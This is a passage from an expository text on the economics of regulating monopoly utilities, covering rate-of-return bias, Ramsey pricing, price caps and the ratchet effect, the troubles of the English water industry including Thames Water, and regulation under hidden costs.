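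Part of that gap may be due to the influence of eastern coal mines on regulators. The mines also wanted scrubbers, which let plants keep burning their high-sulphur coal, and Cicala could not separate the mines' influence from the utilities' own interest in capital. The comparison group also included plants owned by governments and cooperatives, which have no outside shareholders to benefit from a larger rate base.

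Cicala's best-known finding is that deregulated plants cut what they paid for coal by about 12 per cent relative to the matched plants, or $1 billion a year, but paid the same as before for natural gas. Only about a tenth of the coal saving came from switching to low-sulphur coal, so a preference for capital explains little of the saving. Gas is a uniform product with public prices, while each plant needs a particular kind of coal and utilities buy it under confidential contracts. Cicala concludes that regulation works better where the regulator can see what a fair price would be.

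Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) challenged the coal result in a comment under the same title. Using methods less sensitive to extreme cases, they found an effect less than half as large, which they could not distinguish from zero. Many of the extreme cases belonged to one company, which they say had renegotiated its coal contracts before anyone discussed restructuring. Cicala (2021) replied that these plants were stuck in expensive long-term contracts and got market prices only after deregulation, so leaving them out removes the plants with the most to gain. The average saving is therefore uncertain, but the dispute is about coal prices and does not affect the scrubber result.

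### Permitted returns and capital growth

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tested the link between returns and capital more directly by comparing changes in a utility's capital from one rate case to the next with changes in the gap between its permitted return on equity and government bond yields. Across 1,298 cases, a gap one percentage point wider was associated with about 3.4 per cent more capital. The increase was clearest in local distribution lines and equipment. Operating costs showed no clear change. The journal version of their paper gives a range of 2 to 4 per cent for the increase in capital.

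The direction of causation is uncertain. A commission that wants more investment, perhaps to create local jobs, might grant a higher return to get it. The data also do not distinguish new equipment a utility built from equipment it took over from another company.

Even taken at face value, the effect is modest. In a simple example that ignores tax, a utility has $1,000 million of capital, half of it from shareholders. A one-percentage-point increase in the return on equity costs its customers $5 million a year, even if the utility invests in nothing new. At an overall return of 7.5 per cent, an extra 2 to 4 per cent of capital would add $1.5 million to $3 million a year, and customers might get some use out of that capital. This fits the national estimate, in which extra capital accounts for only about $1 billion of the $7 billion a year.

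Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's result also fits the 1962 model less well than it first appears to. In the model, capital grows when the permitted return falls towards the cost of capital, but they found that it grows when the return rises. Petersen looked for the model's pattern and they looked for the opposite one, yet both studies reported support for the Averch–Johnson effect.

A likely explanation is that real utilities face a different constraint from the firm in the model, which expands until customers will not pay for any more capital. Households cut their electricity use only a little when prices rise, so a utility may be limited more by the work of planning projects and getting the commission to approve them. A wider margin makes more of that work worthwhile. This explanation supports the simple arithmetic of the $100 million plant better than it supports the full model.

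### What a limit on one ratio changes

The derivation needs only an optimizer and a binding limit on a ratio that the optimizer can alter in more than one way, so it isn't specific to electricity. The commission wants the firm to meet the limit on (R − wL)/K by cutting prices, which lowers the numerator. But the firm can also meet it by raising K, through any decision that affects K.

One such decision is which markets to enter. Averch and Johnson showed that a regulated firm may expand into another regulated market even at a loss. Suppose it invests $100 million there and earns only $5 million a year after running costs, which is $2 million less than its investors require. If the same 10 per cent limit covers both markets, the firm may collect another $5 million from its monopoly customers, which leaves it with $3 million more than its investors require. It can therefore drive out a competitor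 that has lower costs but no monopoly customers to charge.

Higher prices at busy hours would reduce peak demand and therefore the need for new plants. Such prices are rare in the United States, which the lecture notes treat as another sign of the bias towards capital.

The incentive can also outlast a reform that removes much of the rate base. When states took power plants away from utilities, the utilities kept their transmission and distribution lines, which remained under rate-of-return regulation. Cicala (2025), in *Restructuring the Rate Base*, asked why customers seemed to benefit so little from cheaper generation. Nine years after giving up its plants, the average restructured utility held $450 million (9.5 per cent) more in lines and related equipment than similar utilities nearby. Customers also paid a return on this additional equipment.

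## Ramsey pricing: sharing a fixed cost among customers

Once a commission has set how much a utility may collect, it has to decide how much each group of customers will pay. A utility may serve households, shops and factories, and much of its fixed cost can't be attributed to any one group.

The theory of how to divide such a cost came from taxation. The economist Arthur Pigou asked Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician, how best to raise revenue from taxes on goods, given that such taxes distort what people buy. Ramsey published his answer in 1927, and Stiglitz's *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (2014) calls it a landmark in public finance. The same reasoning applies to a monopoly's prices because a markup over marginal cost works like a tax, and the fixed cost is the revenue it has to raise. Marcel Boiteux applied it to public monopolies in 1956,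 in an article later translated as *On the management of public monopolies subject to budgetary constraints* (Boiteux, 1971). He was then a manager in France's nationalized electricity industry, according to Singh's paper on public-sector pricing.

### The rule

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that each group's purchases depend only on its own price. The prices that cover the fixed cost with the least loss of welfare then satisfy, for every group,

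(p − c)/p = k/ε,

where p is the group's price, c is marginal cost and k is a number that is the same for all groups. The less a group reacts to price, the higher its markup.

To see why, raise one group's price slightly. Its purchases fall by εq/p for each dollar of increase, where q is the quantity it buys. Each lost unit was worth p to the buyer and cost c to supply, so society loses p − c on it. The extra money customers pay on the units they still buy is only a transfer. For each dollar of increase,

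surplus lost = (p − c) × εq/p

money gained = q − (p − c) × εq/p.

The first amount divided by the second, λ, is the welfare lost per extra dollar collected. If λ were higher for one group than for another, the regulator could cut that group's price, raise the other's, and collect the same money with less harm. So λ must be equal for all groups at the best prices. Setting the first line equal to λ times the second and rearranging gives the rule, with k = λ/(1 + λ).

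k measures how far the firm must raise its prices above marginal cost to break even. With no fixed cost to recover, k is 0 and everyone pays marginal cost. A monopolist free to charge each group what it likes sets its markups as if k were 1. Joskow points out that Ramsey prices therefore have the same structure as an unregulated monopolist's prices, but at a lower level.

### Two groups of water customers

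Suppose a waterworks with the same costs as before (1,200 fixed and 20 per unit) serves two groups. Group A's demand is p = 120 − 2q and group B's is p = 70 − q. At a price of 20, each group would buy 50 units. The table measures welfare loss relative to that outcome.

| Pricing | Price for A | Price for B | Units to A | Units to B | Profit | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 | −1,200 | 0 |
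| Ramsey | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 150 |
| One break-even price | 35.7 | 35.7 | 42.2 | 34.3 | 0 | 185 |
| Unregulated monopoly | 70 | 45 | 25 | 25 | 675 | 938 |

At the Ramsey prices, group A pays 20 above marginal cost on 40 units and group B pays 10 above it on 40 units, raising 800 + 400 = 1,200. Multiplying each group's elasticity by its markup as a share of price gives k = 0.25 for both groups (0.5 × 1/2 for A and 0.75 × 1/3 for B). Raising either price by another dollar would destroy about 10 of surplus and bring in about 30, so λ is one third for both groups.

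Each group gives up 10 units that it valued at more than 20. The loss is ½ × 20 × 10 = 100 for group A and ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 for group B. A single price reduces group A's loss but increases group B's by more, so the total rises from 150 to about 185.

The saving of 35 is small compared with what each group gains or loses. Moving from the single price to Ramsey prices makes group B about 212 better off and group A about 177 worse off.

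### What the regulator has to know

To apply the rule, the regulator needs to know the firm's costs, which it may not, and the elasticity of each group's demand at prices that may never have been tried. If one product can replace another, the regulator also needs to know how the price of each affects sales of the other. Warskett and de Fontenay (1981), in *The Regulatory Process Under Partial Information*, reviewed attempts to estimate these figures for Canadian telephone services. The estimates varied so widely that they considered Ramsey prices "hardly more than a theoretical ideal".

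If the regulator confused the two groups of water customers and charged A 30 and B 40, the welfare loss would be 225 and the firm would fall 150 short of its fixed cost. Joskow describes a related real-world mistake. In the 1960s and 1970s, several countries made electricity so cheap at night that many customers installed electric heating, and demand peaked on cold winter nights.

Customers also have reason to mislead the regulator. Every group would like to appear ready to leave if its price goes up.

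### Charging most to those with the fewest alternatives

Demand tends to be inelastic when people cannot do without a service or get it elsewhere. Group A might be households that need water for drinking and washing, and group B might be car washes that could drill their own wells. Under Ramsey pricing, the households pay two thirds of the fixed cost because they have no alternative. Vogelsang (1991), in *A Non-Bayesian Incentive Mechanism Using Two-Part Tariffs*, observes that this makes such prices politically unpopular.

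One reply is that the households may do worse under equal prices. Suppose the car washes can get water from their own wells for 33. No single price of 33 or less covers the waterworks' costs, and at any higher price the car washes leave. The households must then cover the whole 1,200 alone, at a price of 60. If the car washes are charged 30, they stay and contribute 400, and the households pay only 40. This defence holds only if the car washes would really leave, and both they and the firm may want to exaggerate that threat.

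The reply also leaves open how much the regulator should care about who pays. Under Ramsey's rule, a dollar lost by a poor household counts the same as a dollar gained by a car wash. A regulator could give poor customers' losses more weight, and Stiglitz writes that taking distribution into account changes the best pattern of taxes in important ways. But customers with inelastic demand are not always poor, so a general discount for them may be a clumsy way to help those who are.

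### Fixed fees and help for poorer customers

The two-part charges that Coase favoured can avoid the welfare loss altogether. Suppose each group has ten identical households. If all twenty pay a fee of 60 plus 20 per unit, the fees raise the 1,200 the firm needs and each group buys the efficient 50 units. Compared with Ramsey pricing, each household in group A gains 30 and each in group B loses 15.

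The regulator can also use the fee to help poor households without distorting how much water anyone uses. If two households pay no fee, the other eighteen pay about 67 instead of 60, and the price per unit stays at 20. Vogelsang suggests that fees would ideally depend on income, but notes that a utility cannot easily observe it. He proposes basing them on past consumption instead, or setting low "lifeline" rates for particular groups. Past consumption is an imperfect guide to income, since a large poor family may use more water than a rich couple.

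A uniform fee would drive away light users. The firm can keep them by offering two plans, one with a low fee and a high unit price and the other with a high fee and a low unit price. Light users choose the first and heavy users the second, so the regulator needs to know roughly how demand varies across the population but not which customers are light users. The light users' unit price must stay high enough to stop heavy users from switching, so some welfare loss remains. Joskow reports that electricity, gas and telephone companies have used such tariffs since the early twentieth century. He cites a result by Robert Willig that some tariff of this general type can always improve on Ramsey prices.

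### Captive shippers on American railways

American freight railways are a practical case of pricing by demand. By the 1970s the industry was in financial trouble. Its share of freight between cities had fallen from about 75 per cent in the late 1920s to 40 per cent in 1970, and regulation made its prices slow to respond to competition from lorries. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railways charge more to customers with fewer alternatives. According to InterVISTAS's *An Examination of the STB's Approach to Freight Rail Rate Regulation* (2016), a consultants' report for the federal regulator, Congress reasoned much as in the car-wash example that uniform prices would push some customers onto the roads and leave the rest to pay for the track.

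Captive shippers are customers with no effective alternative to one railway. They account for perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of rail traffic and include many coal and chemical producers. A captive shipper can challenge a price only if it exceeds 180 per cent of the railway's variable cost. In the water example, group A's price of 40 is 200 per cent of variable cost and group B's is 150 per cent, so only group A could challenge its price.

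The Interstate Commerce Commission, then the railway regulator, had to decide when such a price was unreasonable. It considered dividing the fixed costs by formula but rejected the formulas as arbitrary. *Constrained Market Pricing and Revenue Adequacy* (McCullough, 2015) describes the commission's 1985 policy as a practical substitute for calculating Ramsey prices. Under this policy, railways set their own prices, but a captive shipper need not pay more than its stand-alone cost, the price an efficient new railway built for its traffic would have to charge.

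Calculating this ceiling requires no elasticities, but it may be much higher than the Ramsey price. Group A's stand-alone price is 60, while its Ramsey price is 40. A shipper can lower the ceiling by including other customers' traffic on its imaginary railway. If group B's contribution of 400 is included, group A's ceiling falls to 40. The result then depends on group B's price already being right.

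Designing an imaginary railway is also expensive. Congress's audit office, GAO (1987), found that preparing a large case could cost more than $500,000. Most shippers who filed complaints after 1980 settled. Of those who didn't settle, only one had won a lower rate, although five cases were still open and two were on appeal. Regulators later added simpler procedures for smaller cases.

The 1985 policy also held that captive shippers should stop paying higher rates than others once a railway no longer needs the extra money to stay financially sound. According to Railway Age's *STB Chided on Rail Revenue Constraint*, regulators had still not written rules for this more than four decades after the Staggers Act. Without a limit on total profit, a railway that prices by demand can raise its rates from the Ramsey level towards the monopoly level.

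### The Vogelsang–Finsinger procedure

A monopolist already has good reason to learn its customers' elasticities, and its most profitable prices have the Ramsey structure. Vogelsang and Finsinger (1979), in *A Regulatory Adjustment Process for Optimal Pricing by Multiproduct Monopoly Firms*, proposed letting the firm choose its relative prices while a simple rule lowers the overall level. Each year, the firm may charge any prices at which last year's purchases would have cost customers no more than the firm spent last year:

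(new price for A × last year's sales to A) + (new price for B × last year's sales to B) ≤ last year's total spending.

The regulator needs only the firm's accounts. In the 1978 working paper of the same title, Vogelsang and Finsinger drew the "ironical conclusion" that commissions should fire their economists and regulated firms should hire some.

Suppose the waterworks starts at its monopoly prices of 70 and 45. It sells 25 units to each group and spends 1,200 + 50 × 20 = 2,200. Next year, 25 times the sum of its two prices may not exceed 2,200, so the sum may not exceed 88. The most profitable pair within that limit is 52 and 36. Repeating the calculation each year gives the following results.

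| Year | Price for A | Price for B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before regulation | 70 | 45 | 675 |
| 1 | 52 | 36 | 432 |
| 2 | 43.5 | 31.8 | 149 |
| 3 | 40.9 | 30.5 | 41 |
| 4 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 10 |

Customers can always repeat last year's purchases and save at least as much as the firm's profit that year, so they gain whenever the firm made money the year before. The firm keeps whatever it earns while prices are falling, as a reward for finding the right prices.

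In a survey of regulatory theory, Armstrong and David Sappington list the conditions for prices to reach the Ramsey level. Demand and costs must stay constant, average cost must fall as output grows, and the firm must maximize each year's profit without regard to the next. The last condition is the least plausible, because this year's spending sets next year's limit.

Their survey includes a model with one product and no fixed cost, in which the rule sets each year's price equal to the previous year's cost per unit. Suppose a firm needs to spend 20 per unit, starts at a price of 60 and sells 100 − p units at price p. If it spends only what it needs to, it earns 40 × 40 = 1,600 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because its price drops to 20. If it deliberately spends 30 per unit in the first year, it earns only 30 × 40 = 1,200 that year. Its price in the second year is then 30, and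 by returning to the true cost of 20 it earns 10 on each of 70 units, or 700. The waste lowers the firm's first-year profit by 400 and raises its second-year profit by 700. An audit would confirm the first year's spending, because the firm really spent the money.

Sappington (1980), in *Strategic Firm Behavior under a Dynamic Regulatory Adjustment Process*, showed that the procedure can also reward less obvious forms of waste, such as excessive research, inefficient inputs and overspending to stimulate demand. Under what he considered reasonable conditions, the total surplus of customers and the firm ends up well below what it would be without regulation.

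Warskett and de Fontenay noted that inflation can push even an honest firm into losses because its prices follow last year's costs. A firm whose costs keep falling faster than the procedure adjusts can earn profits indefinitely.

Vogelsang later applied the procedure to two-part tariffs. The yearly fee equals last year's spending per customer, minus the new unit price times last year's average purchase. The firm recovers each dollar it wastes this year as exactly one dollar in fees next year, so it loses the interest and has no reason to waste. Prices move towards marginal cost. The result holds if no customer leaves because of the fee. Vogelsang thought this was realistic for most utilities in rich countries, but less so for poor households. If customers leave, wasting money can become profitable again. For that case he suggested lengthening the regulatory lag by basing prices on the firm's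 actual costs only at long intervals.

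## Price caps and the problem of resetting them

A utility under rate-of-return regulation keeps any cost savings only until its next rate case. Under a price cap, the regulator deliberately creates this delay by fixing a ceiling on prices for several years, usually five, and not adjusting it in response to the firm's profits until the period ends.

### Littlechild's formula

When Margaret Thatcher's government announced in 1982 that it would sell British Telecom (BT), the national telephone monopoly, it needed a way to control BT's prices. The Department of Industry favoured limiting BT's rate of return. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, cited the problems of that method in America and proposed a levy on profits instead. Ministers asked Stephen Littlechild, an economist at the University of Birmingham, to judge between the two. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*,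 Littlechild (2024) recalls that he could recommend neither and had about a week left to write up an alternative.

He adapted it from a bond that BT's financial advisers had helped to design, which came with a condition that the company keep its price rises at least two percentage points below inflation. His report, *Regulation of British Telecommunications’ Profitability* (Littlechild, 1983), turned the condition into a rule called RPI − X. RPI is the retail price index, then the usual British measure of inflation, and X is a number fixed in advance:

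new ceiling = old ceiling × (1 + inflation − X)

If the price starts at 40, inflation is 3 per cent and X is 5 per cent, the ceiling falls by 2 per cent a year and reaches about 36.2 after five years. Other prices rise by 16 per cent over the same period, so customers pay 22 per cent less in real terms. The firm's actual costs don't change the ceiling before the review. If the firm has cut its cost per unit to 33 by the end of the five years, it keeps 3.2 on every unit, but if its cost is still 38, it loses 1.8.

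A cap can exempt costs the firm does not control. When the government sold British Gas in 1986, it let the company pass on to customers the cost of the gas it bought, which was nearly half of its total costs. According to the World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*, that cost then fell significantly and customers benefited directly.

Littlechild wanted to cap only line rentals and local calls because he expected competition for BT's other services. He and the economist Michael Beesley wrote in 1983 that such a cap "holds the fort" until competitors arrive and is inappropriate where none will arrive, but the government applied one to water in 1989.

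### How a regulator chooses X

The Treasury thought X for BT should be between 3 and 5 per cent, and perhaps as high as 7.5. BT offered between 0 and 1. The two sides took about 15 months to agree on 3, and did so only after extending the cap to long-distance calls, which were more profitable. Littlechild had expected a few weeks of bargaining. He reasoned that investors would pay less for the shares if X was high, so the government was choosing between lower prices for customers and more money for the Treasury.

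That reasoning doesn't work at a review, because investors have already paid for their shares and a higher X takes money from them. Setting X too high risks the "hold-up" that Joskow describes, while setting it too low makes customers overpay for five years, so the regulator has to estimate what an efficient firm would need.

The waterworks from the earlier examples charges 40 per unit and sells 60 units a year. If sales and inflation stay constant, it collects about 11,300 in revenue over five years with an X of 5 and about 10,630 with an X of 7. To choose between these values of X, the regulator must estimate the revenue the firm needs to within 6 per cent. It adds up the same costs as in an American rate case, but has to forecast them for five years instead of one.

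Tim Eggar, a Conservative MP, raised the difficulty within days of the report's publication. He asked whether the formula assumed that BT was already efficient, and whether somebody should have reserve powers to examine its costs (Hansard, 1983).

Littlechild tried to set price caps without a cost inquiry. In 1987, when he was on the panel advising on Manchester Airport's cap, he suggested an X of 1 because the government had just chosen 1 for the larger British Airports Authority. In explaining that earlier figure, the government had described its forecasts and financial ratios and then said only that "a value of 1 was chosen". He also proposed the same X for all ten water authorities, so that each would have to match the others' efficiency, but ministers decided that the authorities' costs were too different. Littlechild now says he underestimated how hard it was to set X without reference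 to the rate of return.

A price cap review still differs from a rate case in that it comes at a fixed time, so the firm cannot wait for a convenient moment to file. Beesley and Littlechild (1989), in *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom*, also found more room for bargaining than under American rules. They thought price regulation would work better where technology changes slowly, which would count against using it for AI services.

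### The ratchet effect

Suppose a firm under a five-year cap discovers at the start of year 4 how to save £10 million a year. If it acts at once, it keeps £20 million before the regulator passes the saving to customers at the next review. If it waits until the next cap begins in year 6, it keeps £50 million. Waiting is more profitable even after allowing for interest at 7 per cent, and customers get the lower price five years later. This is an example of the ratchet effect, a firm's reluctance to perform well now because doing so will bring stricter terms later.

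Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole modelled the ratchet effect in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985). A planner sets a firm's incentives in two successive periods but cannot commit in the first to the terms of the second. Only the firm knows how efficient it is. If it performs well in the first period, the planner learns that it is efficient and demands more in the second, so an efficient firm may imitate an inefficient one. The planner can offer stronger rewards at the start to induce an efficient firm to reveal itself, but then it gives up more of the gains. It would do better if it could commit not to exploit what it learns.

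Littlechild's experience shows why such a promise is hard to keep. He became the electricity regulator in 1989 and had to reset the caps of the 12 distribution companies in England and Wales. In August 1994 he proposed price cuts of 11 to 17 per cent, which the newspapers thought too lenient. That winter one of the companies, Northern Electric, fought off a takeover by promising its shareholders more than £500 million. The offer suggested that the companies had far more money to spare than he had assumed. He reopened the review just before the new caps took effect and later imposed a further cut of 10 to 13 per cent. Customers gained, but every regulated company could see that revealing spare money might lead to a tighter cap. Littlechild writes that he was attempting incentive regulation while the media demanded rate-of-return regulation.

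Regulators can weaken the ratchet. One method lets a firm keep each saving for five years, no matter when it makes the saving, so it has no reason to wait for a review. Norway's electricity regulator bases 70 per cent of a network company's allowed revenue on a norm drawn from comparable companies and 30 per cent on the company's own costs two years earlier. A company that cuts its costs by 10 kroner therefore loses about 3 kroner in later revenue. Some British regulators have also offered menus of contracts that reward a firm for forecasting its costs honestly.

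### Revenue caps and profit sharing

Norway's rule is a revenue cap, which limits the total a firm may collect rather than the prices it charges. It suits networks whose costs depend little on how much customers use. Under a price cap of 40, the waterworks earns 20 on each extra unit it sells, so it has little reason to help customers save water, whereas it gains nothing by selling more under a revenue cap.

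A revenue cap can also permit the prices that regulation is meant to prevent. The waterworks can collect 2,400 by selling 60 units at 40 or 40 units at 60, and an unregulated monopolist would charge 60. A regulator who caps revenue therefore still has to watch prices.

Profit sharing returns part of any unexpected profit to customers before the next review. With an equal split, a firm that saves £10 million a year keeps £5 million. Sharing reduces the damage from a badly chosen X, because a forecasting error that would have given the firm £20 million now gives it £10 million. But it also halves the reward for cutting costs. The regulator must audit profits every year, which again gives the firm a reason to overstate its costs.

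### Quality, maintenance and safety

A firm under a price cap profits just as much when it skips a job as when it finds a way to do the job that saves the same amount. A water company's customers can't leave if the service gets worse, as a competitive firm's customers would. Rate-of-return regulation has the opposite bias where quality depends on equipment, because it rewards firms for investing more capital (the Averch–Johnson effect).

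Maintenance is especially easy to neglect. A company that skips £10 million of pipe repairs a year keeps £50 million by the end of a five-year cap, and the pipes may not burst until long afterwards. If the regulator allows for the repairs again when it sets the next cap, customers pay for them twice.

Safety margins create a similar problem. Suppose that spending £5 million a year on precautions removes a 2 per cent annual chance of an accident that would do £500 million of damage. The precautions prevent £10 million of expected damage a year, so they are worth buying. But if an accident would cost the firm only £100 million in fines and lost business, its own expected loss is £2 million a year, and it gains £3 million a year by not taking them. A regulator who looks only at results over five years will probably see nothing wrong, because there is about a 90 per cent chance of no accident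 in that time.

Regulators use financial incentives to maintain service quality. Norway reduces each network company's revenue by the estimated cost that power cuts impose on its customers. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka's *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution* (2010) found that power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, but that quality standards could offset the effect. Quality targets work only for what the regulator can measure, and they may draw the firm's effort away from everything else.

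### Evidence from telephone companies

BT's cap tightened at each of its first few reviews. X rose from 3 per cent in 1984 to 4.5 in 1989, 6.25 in 1991 and 7.5 in 1993. Together, these caps required the prices they covered to fall by about half relative to inflation by 1997. New technology was making telephone calls cheaper everywhere, so the cap was only partly responsible for the fall. The increases in X also fit the ratchet effect, because BT's good results led to stricter terms.

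BT's first price cap had no quality target. Foreman-Peck reports in *The Impact of Privatisation and Liberalisation upon British Telecom* that public concern about BT's service peaked in 1987. Eight in ten customers had rated the service efficient in 1983, but the share then fell. A strike by BT's engineers in early 1987 made matters worse, so the cap was not the only cause. The regulator pressed BT to publish figures on faults and repairs, and BT later agreed to compensate customers for long delays.

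American states provide a better comparison because they changed their rules at different times. Chunrong Ai and David Sappington studied the period from 1986 to 1999 in *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (2002). Telephone companies modernised their networks more under price caps and profit sharing than under rate-of-return regulation. Costs were lower under these two plans only where local competition was strong enough. Household prices, profits and total investment showed little systematic difference. In a 2004 study with Salvador Martinez, they found that service quality under incentive regulation was better on some measures and worse on others, such as delays in fixing faults. The American evidence supports a modest benefit from price caps and suggests that they work best alongside competition.

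### Water in England and Wales

Household water suppliers never faced competition. In 1989 the government sold ten regional companies that supply water and take away sewage. They had to invest heavily to meet higher standards, so their caps let prices rise by inflation plus a figure called K, initially between 3 and 7 per cent. Ofwat, the economic regulator, now resets the caps every five years. Its 2024 review provided £104 billion for the five years to 2030, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (2026) projects that bills will rise by 36 per cent between 2025 and 2030.

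The water companies have borrowed heavily while paying large dividends. Wyatt (2026), in *What plan for water?*, cites the Liberal Democrats' figures of £70 billion in debt and £83 billion in dividends since 1989. The party adjusted the dividends for inflation but apparently not the debt, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Debt alone is also not a sign of failure, because borrowing helped pay for new pipes and treatment works.

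Ofwat's price formula may have encouraged water companies to borrow too much. It sets the permitted return as if each company had a standard mix of debt and equity, so a company could raise its shareholders' return by replacing equity with debt, though this left it less able to absorb losses. Suppose a company has £1,000 million of capital, and Ofwat assumes that 60 per cent is debt at 4 per cent interest and the rest is equity earning 9 per cent. Ofwat allows it £60 million a year, of which £36 million is for shareholders. If the company actually borrows 80 per cent at 4.5 per cent, it pays £36 million in interest and has £24 million left, a 12 per cent return on its shareholders' £200 million. But if costs exceed the forecast by £30 million, a company with the standard mix still has £6 million left after interest, while the more indebted one is £6 million short of what it owes in interest.

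The same is true of maintenance. Addleshaw Goddard's *What is the Cunliffe Report?* explains that money a company does not spend on maintaining its assets counts as an efficiency saving, which it can spend elsewhere or pay out as dividends. The Cunliffe report itself, the government-commissioned *Final Report* of the Independent Water Commission (2025), found that statistical comparisons between companies dominate Ofwat's price reviews. It also called for far greater clarity about the condition of pipes and other assets. Without that information, Ofwat cannot tell from spending comparisons whether a company is efficient or is letting its network decay.

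Sewage spills show what can happen when nobody measures the harm. British sewers often carry both sewage and rainwater, and overflow pipes release the mixture into rivers and the sea when it rains hard. In 2010 only about 7 per cent of England's storm overflows had monitors, and the water companies did not finish installing them until the end of 2023. The Environment Agency, which enforces pollution rules, counted about 450,000 spills in 2024, lasting a total of 3.6 million hours. The monitors record how long a spill lasts but not how much sewage escapes.

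Thames Water, which has 16 million customers, combines all of these problems. Its debt had reached £19.8 billion by September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan*, 2026). Its half-year profit before tax fell from £414 million to £156 million (Business Quarter, *Thames Water debt rises as profits fall*, 2026). MPs on the EFRA Committee expect it to face over £900 million in penalties over five years, or about £180 million a year (*Reject Thames Water investors*, 2026). They describe a "doom loop" in which fines leave the company with less money to fix the faults that caused them.

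Cunliffe's commission suggested that a failing company may need relief from fines while it recovers. The MPs object that this would reward failure. Fines do little good once a company has no profit left, but excusing them would teach other companies that enough debt protects them from punishment.

### The formula and its enforcement

The water companies broke no rule by keeping unspent maintenance money or borrowing more than Ofwat assumed. The price formula rewarded both, and more inspectors would not have changed that. More inspectors could have helped with sewage, because the companies already needed permits to discharge it. The EFRA Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) calls for clear standards for inspections and proper checks on the data companies supply about themselves.

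Enforcement against failing companies also came too late. Ofwat put Thames Water under closer monitoring in 2024, after its shareholders had given up on it. The government and Ofwat can ask the High Court to appoint an administrator to run a company that fails in its basic functions, but the law is so vague that in practice only insolvency seems a safe ground for asking.

Two comparisons suggest that the formula cannot fully explain the companies' performance. The Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill* reports the Environment Agency's ratings for 2025, in which the nine large English companies scored 16 stars out of 36, the lowest total since ratings began in 2011. Severn Trent got four stars and Thames Water got one, although Ofwat regulates both in the same way. The MPs also found that drinking water supply works relatively well. The same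 companies provide it under the same price limits, but it has its own inspectorate. Part of the difference may be that inspectors can test water at the tap more easily than they can examine a buried sewer.

Cunliffe's commission proposed changing both the formula and its enforcement. It recommended protecting money meant for maintenance, adding supervisors who know each company, and merging Ofwat with the drinking water inspectorate and the water functions of the environmental regulators. CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* reports that the government confirmed in July 2025 that it would abolish Ofwat. The government published its plans in January 2026 and promised a Water Bill that year, but it had not introduced one by early December, and the Cabinet Office now says the bill will come in 2027. The MPs want the new regulatory framework in place by 2030. They support a single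 regulator only tentatively, partly because they fear the companies could capture it.

Ofwat therefore still has to decide what happens to Thames Water. The company's senior creditors have offered to provide £3.5 billion of new equity and write off £6.4 billion of debt, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). They would also give the government a "golden share" with special oversight powers. The board recommended the plan in December 2026, although the MPs had urged ministers to reject the creditors' earlier proposals. Wraight's *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors* (2026) reports that the creditors have agreed to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, subject to a court hearing on 13 January.

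## Regulating a firm whose costs only it knows

Rate cases and price cap reviews both depend on cost figures that come from the firm. In the late 1970s, economists began to ask what a regulator should do if it can never know the true costs. They looked for terms that would lead a profit-seeking firm to reveal what it knows, and worked out how much the regulator would have to pay for that information.

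### Hidden information and hidden action

A water company may know, when its regulator does not, that the rock under its streets makes pipes expensive to lay. Economists call this hidden information, or adverse selection. The company also decides how hard to bargain with its contractors, which is a hidden action, or moral hazard. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2007) treats the two as separate complications that a regulator may face at once.

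Hidden costs and hidden effort call for different remedies. A fixed price gives the company a reason to bargain hard, because it keeps what it saves. But the price must be high enough to cover the costs of a company with rocky ground, so a company with soft ground makes an easy profit. Paying the company's actual costs removes that profit, but also removes the reason to bargain. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents, whose abilities and actions may both be hidden from their designers.

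### Paying the firm the whole surplus

Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat proposed in 1979 that a regulator let the firm choose its own price and then pay it the entire consumer surplus at that price. Suppose a town's demand for water is P = 100 − Q, as before, and the waterworks has a marginal cost of either 20 or 30. Only the firm knows which, and the regulator considers the two equally likely. The regulator does know the fixed cost, which customers cover through a separate fee, so the example leaves it out.

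At a price p, consumer surplus is (100 − p)²/2. If a firm receives this amount on top of its sales revenue, its profit equals the total surplus, which is largest when the price equals marginal cost. A firm with a marginal cost of 20 therefore charges 20 and earns 3,200, while a firm with a marginal cost of 30 charges 30 and earns 2,450. The regulator needs to know only the demand curve to calculate the payment.

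The price is efficient in both cases, but customers gain nothing, because they or the taxpayers pay the firm everything the water is worth to customers. The regulator can recover some of this money by charging for the licence. It cannot charge more than 2,450 without driving away a high-cost firm, so a low-cost firm would still keep 750.

### The Baron–Myerson model

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) derives the best policy for a regulator that cares more about customers than about profit. Its model allows any cost within a range, but the version here has two possible costs, as in Armstrong and Sappington's *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*. The regulator values a dollar of profit at half a dollar of consumer surplus.

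The regulator asks the firm for its marginal cost and announces in advance what price and payment will follow from each answer. It can limit itself to schemes in which the firm does best by telling the truth. If a low-cost firm would get a certain price and payment by lying under some scheme, the regulator could promise that price and payment to any firm that reports a low cost, and the result would be the same without the lie. This argument is called the revelation principle. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates it to 1973–1979 and compares it with the "fair play principle" that the Soviet control theorist V. N. Burkov formulated in 1969.

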